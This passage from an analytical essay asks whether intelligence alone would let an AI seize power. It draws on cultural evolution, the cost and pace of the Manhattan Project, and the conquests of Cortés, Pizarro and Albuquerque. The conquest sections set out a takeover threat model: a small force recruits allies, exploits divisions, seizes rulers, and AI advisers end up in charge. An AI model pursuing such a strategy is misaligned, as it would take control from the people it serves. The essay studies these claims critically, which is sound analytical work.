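The simplest reply is that other apes also live in groups and have had just as long to accumulate knowledge. Stewart-Williams himself notes that chimpanzees fished for termites with twigs ten thousand years ago and still do. Their nut-cracking, which uses one stone as a hammer and another as an anvil, may have developed in several steps, but they have never made anything like a kayak. A group accumulates little knowledge unless its members have minds that can keep and improve what they learn.

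Henrich would not disagree. He thinks that human brains tripled in size because people had more and more cultural knowledge to acquire and store, and that natural selection produced a specialised ability to do so. On this view it makes little sense to ask whether brains or culture caused humanity's rise, since each made the other more useful. Premise 3 of the argument still holds in a weaker form, in which intelligence was one cause of that rise because it made culture possible.

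Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, compares the feral children to children who see nothing in their early years. The part of the brain that handles vision develops badly in those children, even though the environment doesn't hold the design for vision. Evolution could rely on light because children have always had it. Children have also always had company, so evolution had no reason to build a mind that grows properly without it. This is a good answer to the claim that solitary minds are impossible, but it doesn't address the adult in the jungle, whose mind has developed perfectly well and who still can't build a rocket.

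Yudkowsky offers DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample to the need for inherited knowledge. After playing itself for three days, with no human games to learn from, it surpassed all the human masters, which no person could do by reinventing Go strategy alone. But a program that knows the rules of Go can simulate millions of games perfectly, and Wills had no comparable way to learn about the enzyme in nardoo. The example is a real exception to the cultural account, because it shows that a mind can do without a particular tradition if it can easily generate its own experience, but it leaves open how many practical problems resemble Go.

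### An heir that can be copied

An AI need not start like Alice. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that human cultural evolution produced the data used to train today's most capable systems.

Grace accepts this, and her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people both at extracting humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. The cultural account may therefore leave them in a stronger position than the account based on individual brains. She adds that some knowledge isn't written down. People pick up habits by living among others, and a factory contains solutions that even its owner could not explain. In 1861, the Yandruwandha had this kind of knowledge about how to prepare nardoo, which the explorers' books did not contain.

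The other difference is that a program's knowledge can be copied whole to another machine, whereas every newborn human has to start again, as Yudkowsky observes. In Henrich's model, perfect copying makes both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ zero. Without the loss term, a skill no longer needs hundreds of learners to survive. But the gain term disappears too, because Henrich's learners improve only through lucky variation. Exact copies of an AI would therefore keep its skill at making bone tools, but would need something other than copying to improve it.

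Improvement has to come from experiment, reasoning or differences between the copies. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues wrote in 2024 that groups of artificial agents still failed at "compounding innovation", in which each discovery makes the next one possible. They expected that better-designed interaction among agents could change this.

Copying also undermines the word "one" in the critics' conclusion. Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't matter whether a system is a single agent or a hundred, as long as it acts coherently. He also thinks human groups combine their abilities badly because speech is a slow way to connect brains. He cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online. Unlike Alice, Kasparov had a lifetime of inherited chess theory to draw on, but the game still shows that adding people doesn't add ability in proportion. Copies that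 share memory might lose much less ability when they work together.

This answers the objection that a lone mind can't match a society's knowledge, but not Grace's point about permission. A million copies without legal standing or access to a laboratory have the knowledge but still need someone's permission to use it.

### Whether the jump can happen twice

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope uses a rough calculation to support his claim that culture removed an obstacle AI developers don't face. The title's "sharp left turn" is a sudden burst of ability during AI training. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. If humans pass on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

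Pope thinks AI training has no comparable waste of learning to eliminate. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses so much more computation than its predecessor that reusing all the old computation would give a far smaller speedup than the human one. He therefore thinks the human jump is no evidence of how fast AI will improve. He allows that rapid progress could come by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research or seeking out new training data, but he expects it to be less abrupt and easier to study in advance.

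Jan Kulveit, another writer on AI safety, replied that nobody understands the human jump well enough to say this. Animals passed on more than genes long before humans existed. Parents teach, young animals imitate, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the animal does something and when it sees another do it. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and animals already had the means, it is odd that they didn't evolve to make fuller use of it much earlier.

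Perhaps, then, something else changed. Fire reduced the energy needed for digestion, symbols made messages robust, and cooperation became easier. Kulveit imagines a world in which anyone who repeats exactly the right 128 bits gains a magic power. Animals there could be very good at copying but lack the right thing to copy until one of them stumbled on it. Such a change would be very sudden, and Pope's calculation doesn't rule it out. Modern children learn a great deal from adults, but this doesn't show that such learning started the process, because thousands of generations of living with culture have since shaped humans, as breeding has shaped the chihuahua.

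A commenter objected that dams and imitation carry far less knowledge than speech and, in particular, don't convey why a technique works. That is fair, and it makes Pope's story more plausible than Kulveit allows. But Pope says the human case should have no influence at all on forecasts. That holds only if he is right about the cause and right that AI has no equivalent. We don't know whether he is right on either point, which also weakens predictions of a sudden jump in AI based on the human one. Kulveit says he is sceptical of strong conclusions in that direction too.

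He also doubted that AI training wastes as little as Pope believes. He suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then checking in a fresh conversation whether it has retained the information, as a person would. If models could keep what they learned from each of their millions of users and share it among all their copies, the result might be another gain of the kind that Pope thinks can't be repeated.

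## The atomic bomb, 1933 to 1945

By the 1930s, people had accumulated a good deal of knowledge about the atom. Yudkowsky's story of the soft animal ends with a nuclear explosion, and this last step is the best documented. Surviving memoranda, payrolls and electricity records allow a fair estimate of how much of the work was thinking and how much was industry.

### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Germany, was annoyed to read about the speech in *The Times*. By his own later account, he was crossing Southampton Row in London when he thought of a way to do it. If an atom of some element gave off two neutrons whenever one neutron split it, a large enough lump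 could sustain the reaction. One splitting would lead to two, two to four, and after eighty doublings the number would pass a million billion billion.

Szilard understood what this could mean, partly because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which countries fight with atomic weapons. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) concludes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a prominent expert's confident dismissal is much weaker evidence than people tend to think.

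The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends Rutherford, pointing out that he was discussing one method, firing protons at atoms with a new particle accelerator. This was about as promising a source of power as antimatter from a laboratory. He was right about the method, but in public he ruled out all the others too. In private he seems to have been less sure, since he told a government minister he had a hunch that nuclear energy might one day decide a war.

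Szilard's foresight did him little good at first, because he didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent on the reaction in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's later investigation of how much difference he made. Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany. He had the idea more than five years before anyone could use it, but his patent neither kept the technology secret nor got the military interested, and the idea alone gave him almost no influence over events.

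### Fission and three slow years

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934, but they thought they were making new, heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize for the work. Another German chemist, Ida Noddack, suggested in 1934 that the atoms might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. A better thinker could probably have recognised fission four years earlier, because the puzzling results were already in print, but someone would still have had to do the chemistry to confirm the idea.

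Once physicists knew about fission, the chain reaction was easy to think of. Ord writes that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California thought of it independently within about a week. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish but couldn't persuade Joliot-Curie, whose paper prompted several governments to start nuclear projects. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, who set up a committee. Over the next three years the American programme spent only about $15 million, and MIRI reports that the committee doesn't seem to have caused the programme's later acceleration.

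Scientists in Britain pushed the work forward. Early in 1940 two refugee physicists there, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than the tons an earlier estimate had suggested. Their secret memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee, a group of scientists that reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The head of the American committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered.

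The United States committed fully to building the bomb in September 1942. That December, Fermi's group in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, proving that the chain reaction worked. The first bomb test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, three weeks before the attack on Hiroshima.

Even people who believed a bomb was possible misjudged the effort it would take. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could build one without turning the United States into "one huge factory", but the project took roughly 0.4 per cent of American output in its most expensive year. The MAUD committee was far too optimistic in thinking a plant would cost $20 million. The American uranium plants cost more than forty times that, and the running cost per bomb was about seventy times the committee's figure.

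### Seven thousand years of progress at once

In 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful by 1945, and five million times by 1960. Her research group, AI Impacts, tried to express the 1945 jump in years of ordinary progress. Its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, first published in 2014, assumes that explosives had been improving at a steady percentage rate since the invention of gunpowder.

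One can roughly reproduce the calculation from standard figures. Gunpowder, in about the year 800, had around half the power of TNT, and the best explosive of 1942 had about 1.8 times. That is a 3.6-fold improvement in some 1,140 years. The bomb was then about 2,500 times as powerful as its best predecessor, and at the old rate such an improvement would have taken

$$1140 \times \frac{\ln 2500}{\ln 3.6} \approx 7000 \text{ years}$$

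Even without gunpowder in the trend, the answer is more than 3,000 years. This strongly supports the claim that a record of past progress can give no hint of what comes next.

AI Impacts found no such jump, however, in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920. An additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 including a share of the development costs. These figures are rough, because the price of the bomb comes from an anecdote and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb and the hundreds of aircraft needed to drop an equivalent load. But they don't suggest that the first atomic bombs were a cheaper way to make an explosion.

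Grace also warns against using the jump as a forecast for AI. When Yudkowsky compares AI with nuclear physics, he has in mind a pile of uranium, in which nothing much happens until a little more material sets off a runaway reaction. But explosive power jumped because nuclear reactions release enormously more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between. The 7,000 years therefore reflect how large an improvement was available to discover, and are little evidence of how clever the discoverers were. Thought can produce huge gains where such an improvement is available, but nobody knows how many more there are.

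### What the money bought

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) breaks down the project's spending to the end of 1945. The last column shows how much of each sum went on construction and other one-off costs rather than daily operation.

| | Cost ($ million) | Share of total | Spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium) | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
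| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos laboratory, New Mexico | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Overheads and heavy water plants | 64 | 3% | 60% |
| **Total** | **1,890** | **100%** | **73%** |

The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2012 money. About 80 per cent of that went on plants to produce the uranium and plutonium. Two of the Oak Ridge plants, K-25 and Y-12, cost more than half the total. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, cost about a seventh as much as K-25.

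Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb at some point during the war. Conditions were so poor that a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left every month. According to the Nuclear Museum, planners designed the town of Oak Ridge for 30,000 people, but it had 75,000 by 1945. Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at most.

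Some accounts exaggerate the project's scale. The army engineer in charge of its plants later claimed that Oak Ridge had used a seventh of US electricity. The physicist Cameron Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked the records and found that the peak was about 0.9 per cent. The engineer was probably thinking of Oak Ridge's share of the regional power company's capacity. The project cost about as much as nine days of the American war effort, so a rich country at war could afford it fairly easily, but it is hard to think of anyone else who could have.

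Cost is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Ord divides the work into "insight", which a few gifted people can supply suddenly, and "grind", which takes money and labour. All the scientific work made up only 8 per cent of the cost, but no country could have bought many more first-rate physicists at any price. Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic ...".

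Germany and the Soviet Union were each short of one of the two. German physicists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Wellerstein notes that Germany never came close to turning this understanding into an industrial programme. It could probably have paid for one, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States did on the bomb. Ord suspects that Germany mainly lacked exceptional scientists, because the Nazis had driven so many of them abroad. The physicists who remained did not make the case for a large programme, as those who had left might have done.

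By October 1945, spies had given the Soviet Union much of the insight it needed, in detailed documents on the American work, and Hiroshima had removed any doubt that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union still took nearly four more years to test one, in August 1949, which is longer than the three years from full American commitment to the Trinity test. One estimate puts the Soviet workforce at 600,000. The war had ruined much of the country and uranium was scarce, so a richer state might have been quicker, but the delay is still hard to reconcile with the idea that thinking took most of the time.

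### The people who foresaw it did not control it

If intelligence is the ability to steer events, it matters that politicians, not the atomic scientists, decided what to do with the bomb. In 1941 Roosevelt left nuclear policy to a small political committee, and the scientists were told to build the bomb and not to discuss its use. Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt liked the idea, but Churchill rejected it. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had been told the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. James Byrnes, the new secretary of state, opposed the idea, and the petition never reached Truman.

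Ord judges that the scientists saw the major issues clearly and had some notable successes, but did not obviously make things better overall. Governments gained power from their foresight. A supporter of the argument from humanity's rise can fairly answer that physicists are experts in physics, not politics, and that a mind better at both would have got its petition to Truman. But the scientists could not have built the bomb without a government, so they were never in a strong position to bargain over it.

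### Two hundred years a week

MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work round the clock and think 10,000 times as fast as people. It says such a system would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week. The arithmetic is right, since 10,000 weeks are about 192 years. The estimate is even conservative, because a human scientist's forty-hour week is less than a quarter of the 168 hours available, and adjusting for that would multiply the figure by about four.

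The calculation converts years of thinking directly into years of progress, but scientists do more than think, as MIRI concedes. New technology usually has to go through rounds of testing. Similarly, a car that went a hundred times faster would not let anyone do their shopping a hundred times faster, because of the traffic and the time spent in the shop.

It is easy to work out how much this matters. Let $f$ be the share of a project's original time that goes on physical work nobody can hurry, and let thinking become $s$ times as fast. Then

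$$\text{speed-up of the whole project} = \frac{1}{f + \dfrac{1-f}{s}}$$

If a ten-year project includes one year of physical work that faster thinking cannot shorten, the project still takes a year even when the other nine years of thinking shrink to nothing. Infinitely fast thinking therefore makes it only ten times as fast, and thinking 10,000 times as fast makes it 9.99 times as fast. If physical work takes half the time, the project can go at most twice as fast. With thinking 10,000 times as fast, a project could go 5,000 times as fast only if physical work took up no more than about one part in 10,000 of the original time. In the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the Trinity test, that would be less than six hours.

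The physical share of those years was certainly larger than that. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford took about a year to reach full-scale construction, and Wellerstein's *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025) notes that uranium and plutonium production determined when the bombings took place. If eighteen months of building and processing were unavoidable, the project could have gone at most about four times faster. Eighteen months is only a guess, and it assumes that someone provides the mines, workers and power stations from the first day. An AI today would need people to provide them.

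Hesitation took up most of the American programme's first three years, and a report sat in a file for months. Quicker and better thinking could have saved a great deal of time, if the people who controlled the funding had listened to it.

### Cleverer designs and fewer tests

In the formula, the project's plan is fixed, but MIRI argues that a better mind would change it. Software developers at Google can and do test several designs in a day. The designers of a space probe can't, so they plan carefully, run simulations and do far fewer tests. Every test would seem slow to a very fast mind, and it could treat every project like a space probe. MIRI also expects such a mind to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which can work and run experiments faster than anything on a human scale.

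This makes $f$ smaller. If better planning cuts the unavoidable work in the ten-year project from a year to about five weeks, the limit rises from ten to a hundred.

Better design might have made a large part of the Manhattan Project's Oak Ridge site unnecessary. Early on, the Americans considered separating uranium with centrifuges, but they ran into practical trouble and gave up. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to work, and they proved about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Ord writes that the improvements were fairly minor and relied on existing engineering techniques. The wartime teams had settled on a basic design too early and only tinkered with it. The later teams still had to build and test centrifuges, however, so this is better evidence that thought can reduce the need for factories than that it can replace experiments.

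Other episodes show why people keep testing. Britain and Germany both mismeasured how well graphite would work in a reactor, perhaps because of impure samples, and the Germans never found out. Faster reasoning from a wrong measurement would not have corrected it, although a careful thinker might have measured again. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the power Los Alamos had predicted, because of an error in the calculations. The scientists had spent longer on that problem than their wartime predecessors had on theirs, but discovered the mistake only when the bomb went off.

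### A century in a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a more cautious forecast than MIRI's. They think that AI able to do the work of human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and that a century's progress in under a decade is more likely than not. A century in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, the same as the limit in the example above and a thousandth of MIRI's figure for thinking speed. To illustrate this, they imagine the twentieth century at ten times its real pace, with the Manhattan Project beginning in October 1926 and the bomb falling on Hiroshima three months later.

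Because new ideas get harder to find and extra researchers tend to get in one another's way, they calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. They round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which gives 10,000-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort, far more than the growth required.

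The factor of ten for experiments and equipment is the weakest part. It makes sense if more thinking can substitute for experiments at some rate, for example through simulations or by getting more out of old data. But if a step takes a fixed amount of time, more research effort won't shorten it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the slowest fields do not set the overall pace. Fast enough advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. They also expect AI systems to plan experiments far better than people do, and robots eventually to carry them out. This is a reasonable way to think about average progress, but it is less useful for a single project, which has to complete all of its steps. In the summer of 1945 Los Alamos was waiting for deliveries from Oak Ridge and Hanford, and a breakthrough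 in mathematics would not have sped them up.

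## Small forces that took large states: Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Hernán Cortés had far less support than the Manhattan Project, which had the richest country in the world behind it. He landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 550 soldiers, defying his superior, the governor of Cuba. Two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used this conquest and two others from the same period to argue that a small group can take over far larger societies with only a modest lead in technology and strategy.

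### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

HistoryNet counts 553 soldiers in Cortés's first force, 13 of them with early firearms and 32 with crossbows, plus 14 cannon and 16 horses. The Aztec Empire had several million people, around 200,000 of them in Tenochtitlan.

On the way inland Cortés fought Tlaxcala, an independent state in the middle of Aztec territory, and then allied with it. In November 1519 the emperor Moctezuma received the Spaniards in his capital, and they took him hostage. The next spring a second Spanish force, about twice the size of Cortés's, landed to arrest Cortés. He left some of his men in the capital, attacked the new arrivals by surprise and added the survivors to his army.

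While Cortés was away, his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died in the fighting that followed, and historians disagree about who killed him. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out, losing perhaps a thousand of their own and several thousand Tlaxcalans. Tlaxcala took in the survivors. If it had turned on them instead, the conquest would probably have ended there.

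Smallpox, which had arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés, killed the next emperor and one of Tlaxcala's rulers. In May 1521 Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan with about a thousand Spaniards, thirteen small ships built for the lake around the city, and a huge army of local warriors. The city fell on 13 August.

### Peru, from 1532

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 men. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had already killed the emperor and his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons had fought a civil war over the throne. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca on 16 November 1532. He left his army outside the town and came with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards attacked with cannon and cavalry, killed at least 2,000 people and captured Atahualpa without losing a man.

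The army outside did not rescue Atahualpa, perhaps because it feared the Spanish would kill him. For months Pizarro gave orders through him, then had him executed in 1533 and marched on the capital, Cusco, with local allies. He installed another prince, Manco Inca, as a puppet. In 1536 Manco rebelled, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cusco for ten months without retaking it. His successors held out in the mountains at Vilcabamba until 1572.

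### The Indian Ocean, from 1506

Afonso de Albuquerque worked for the king of Portugal, who wanted to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by holding a few ports. Albuquerque took Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1507, but secured it only in 1515. He took Goa, in India, early in 1510, lost it to a much larger army and recaptured it that November. In 1511 he took Malacca, which controlled the route to China. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, the port that was supposed to close the Red Sea, so Kokotajlo is too generous in writing that he had completed the plan by that year.

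The table compares the forces in the main battles. Many of the numbers come originally from accounts by the winners, who had reason to exaggerate the size of the enemy.

| | Europeans | Local allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz, 1507 | 460 | – | 30,000 |
| Goa, November 1510 | 1,680 | unknown | 8,000–10,000 |
| Malacca, 1511 | 1,500 | 800 | 20,000 |
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 900–1,300 | 50,000–200,000 | 80,000–300,000 |
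| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 | unknown | 3,000–8,000, mostly unarmed |
| Cusco, 1533 | 250–300 | 40,000 or more | 10,000–100,000 |

The two sides at Tenochtitlan and Cusco may have been about equal in size, but the Spaniards were a tiny part of their own side. A thousand Spaniards with 50,000 allies make up about 2 per cent of an army, and with 200,000 allies about half a per cent.

### Power without a majority of it

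Kokotajlo was answering a view he had heard from Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others. As he summarises it, an agent that wants to take over the world needs more power than everyone else combined, so it must either start with a great deal of power or grow much faster than the rest of the world. A related argument is that an AI would have to be more capable than China, since China is far more capable than any individual and still can't take over the world.

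He thinks the conquests are counterexamples. The invaders had a tiny share of the resources. Their weapons and diplomacy were better than their opponents', but not enormously so. They knew little about the places they were invading, and they fought among themselves. They won anyway, so an AI might not need miraculous technology either.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk later that year, Kokotajlo described how this works. A conqueror needs people to obey him, and he can start with a few. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, and people join him more readily when they expect others to join too. Going from 500 men to 100,000 takes fewer than eight doublings.

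According to one reply to the talk, it follows that if power grows by recruiting, its final size depends mostly on how many people there are to recruit, once the newcomer is good enough to keep growing at all. The richest people in the world aren't a million times cleverer or more hard-working than average. Similarly, the fact that a few hundred men brought down an empire of millions doesn't mean that their advantage was enormous.

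### How large the military advantage was

In the Americas, "modest" understates the gap in weapons. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay quotes a military historian who puts American armies thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia. He says the decisive advantages were old ones, such as horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations, and that a Roman legion would have had many of them if it could have crossed the ocean. Douglas Daniel, who studied the tactics of both sides, also concluded that Spanish infantry tactics and cavalry were critical. Camilla Townsend, in an essay reposted by Hall of Maat, complains that scholars who sympathise with the conquered often avoid admitting how much better equipped the Europeans were.

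Kokotajlo agrees that technology mattered a great deal, but replies that the Spaniards were nearly wiped out several times and that many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a textbook exercise, likewise concludes that Spanish weapons alone could not have overcome such numbers.

Albuquerque's opponents had gunpowder, and the defenders of Goa had some 200 cannon, so the word "modest" fits his campaigns better. According to the Asian Review of Books, the political scientist J. C. Sharman goes further in *Empires of the Weak*, arguing that Europe had no real technological advantage over Asia until the eighteenth century. At sea, though, Portuguese warships were very hard to beat. According to the New York Journal of Books, Sharman thinks this was partly because the large Asian states cared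 little about naval war, and that on land the Europeans relied on local allies and deferred to strong rulers. So where the two sides' technology was closest, the newcomers won ports rather than whole empires.

### Smallpox and the 90 per cent dispute

In a reply to the essay, Matthew Barnett argued that disease explains the American conquests and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He cited estimates that smallpox killed between 60 and 90 per cent of the Inca population within a few years. If he is right, the conquests give more reason to worry about an AI using engineered pandemics than about one using clever strategy.

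Kokotajlo answered that even losing 90 per cent of the population would only have changed the odds from about 10,000 to one to about 1,000 to one. Another commenter traced the disagreement to Kokotajlo's assumption that a society which loses nine-tenths of its people loses nine-tenths of its power. Barnett thought it would lose nearly all of its power, because nobody would be left in charge. He added that smallpox leaves many survivors blind or weak, and that people who don't know what is killing them may turn on one another.

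The timing in Mexico favours Kokotajlo's view, because Cortés had captured Moctezuma and won over Tlaxcala before smallpox arrived. The disease killed his allies as well as his enemies. Peru fits Barnett's view better, since without the epidemic there might have been no civil war for Pizarro to exploit. Kokotajlo suggested comparing the Black Death, which killed a large share of Europe's people. He predicted, but had not yet checked, that few small bands of outsiders had taken over European countries afterwards.

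For a while he added a caveat to his essay, that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew it after reading three history books. I think he should have kept it but attributed the disruption to division instead of disease. Cortés depended on Tlaxcala's war with the Aztecs, and Pizarro on the quarrel between two brothers. Even at Goa, the Portuguese joined an existing conflict between Bijapur, which owned the city, and its rival Vijayanagara.

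### Whose war it was

Many historians now think it is a mistake to ask how a few Spaniards beat an empire. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall stresses that local allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that local people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight books on the subject, reports that Restall now regrets even the phrase "native allies", because it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards. Stefan Rinke, another historian reviewed there, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger Mesoamerican war.

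A HistoryNet review of Restall's later book quotes him calling Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was lucky to survive. The book presents Moctezuma as a capable ruler who, according to Kirkus Reviews, thought he could use the Spaniards to strengthen his own position. The other HistoryNet article, however, says that scholars have long underrated Cortés as a general.

The conquest was also slow. Restall argues that it was still incomplete at the end of the sixteenth century. At first the Spaniards ruled through local nobles and existing systems of tribute, much as the Aztecs had. In Guatemala the Kaqchikel, who had been Spanish allies, revolted twice. Andean fighters adapted, capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder.

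These corrections weaken the picture of a few hundred men overpowering millions, but they do less damage to Kokotajlo's argument, because he already holds that the newcomers won by recruiting allies. He could also fairly say that the speed of a conquest depends on when the defenders lost their last good chance to expel the invaders, which may have been decades before the invaders controlled the countryside. But he has to give up the idea that Cortés was steering events all along, because the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés for their own purposes and the outcome in 1521 was partly their achievement.

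### Expeditions that failed

When someone asked Kokotajlo after his talk about conquistadors who had failed, he guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. There were more failures than that suggests, and some had nothing to do with hunger:

- In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Maya warriors killed about half of a Spanish expedition of roughly a hundred men.
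- Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528. Four survivors of his expedition reached Mexico, eight years later.
- Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. Many of his men froze in the Andes, and he arrived to find that Pizarro's partner had got there first.
- The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 and had lost it by 1556.
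- In North Africa, Portugal and the Habsburgs spent huge amounts of men and money for very little. A Portuguese king died there in battle in 1578 with much of his army.

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his cases. He chose Cortés and Pizarro because they were famous, predicted that he would find a similar story from the same period, and found Albuquerque after about twenty minutes of searching. He argues that three such successes from one corner of Europe cannot be a coincidence. But a search for conquerors leaves out the expeditions that failed. If sixty expeditions each had a one in twenty chance of success, we would expect three to succeed.

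He could make a better reply by counting targets instead of expeditions. The Americas had two great empires, and both fell to the first serious attempt. That record is striking, but it may have as much to do with the targets as with the attackers. In an empire with one ruler, a system of tribute and many resentful subjects, an invader has something to seize and people to recruit. The Maya, who had no single ruler to kidnap, kept their last independent kingdom until 1697.

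### Knowing what the other side might do

Kokotajlo attributes the pattern to experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had spent decades building forts along the African coast. Before he left, Pizarro had talked to Cortés about Mexico. The Incas seem to have known nothing of what had happened there.

When one commenter compared Atahualpa's capture to the kind of strategy that a weaker mind cannot imagine, another objected, seemingly correctly, that the Incas understood deception perfectly well. Atahualpa could have understood the plan at once if someone had described it to him, but he had no reason to expect that 168 men would dare to try it. A person in 1517 looking at the design of an air conditioner, by contrast, would not have understood how it could cool a room.

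Kokotajlo offers Japan as a contrast. Before Commodore Perry arrived in 1853, Dutch traders had warned the Japanese government that an American fleet was coming, and Japan's ruler kept well away from the visitors. Japan made concessions but stayed independent and soon modernised. Kokotajlo admits that Japanese unity and the Americans' greater restraint may have mattered more than the warning or the ruler's distance.

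The conquistadors had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered, so these cases cannot show what a better brain would do. Kokotajlo says that if the Spaniards had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger. That is true of the claim that small forces can win, but it makes the conquests less useful as evidence about intelligence, because the Spaniards would then have won through knowledge, coordination and surprise. He applies the cases to AI by suggesting that an intelligent system could get from reasoning what Pizarro got from experience. Perhaps it could, but the case of Wills at Cooper Creek shows that some knowledge has to come from people who already have it.

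### Why people helped

The conquests give a detailed answer to the objection that an AI would face governments that already control the essential resources. Cortés faced such a government too, and he got food, porters, shelter and most of his army from people who wanted the Aztecs gone. Kokotajlo therefore imagines a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the side with advisers wins and the advisers turn out to be in charge.

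Tlaxcala had good reasons to ally with the Spanish. It had been at war with the Aztecs for generations, and the Spanish had useful weapons and were few enough to look manageable. Tlaxcala also did better from the alliance than most, since the Spanish crown gave it privileges that other peoples lacked. But it never regained its independence, and the epidemics that followed killed most of its people.

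## Exceptionally clever people and how much power they gain

Differences between individuals are a more direct test than the conquests of how much power a better brain brings. If intelligence brings power, the cleverest people should run the world, but on the whole they don't.

Chollet made this objection in the 2017 essay that MIRI quotes at length. He wrote that if the brain were the defining factor in solving problems, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and "would take over the world". Since they do neither, he saw no reason to expect a superhuman artificial brain to have exceptional power.

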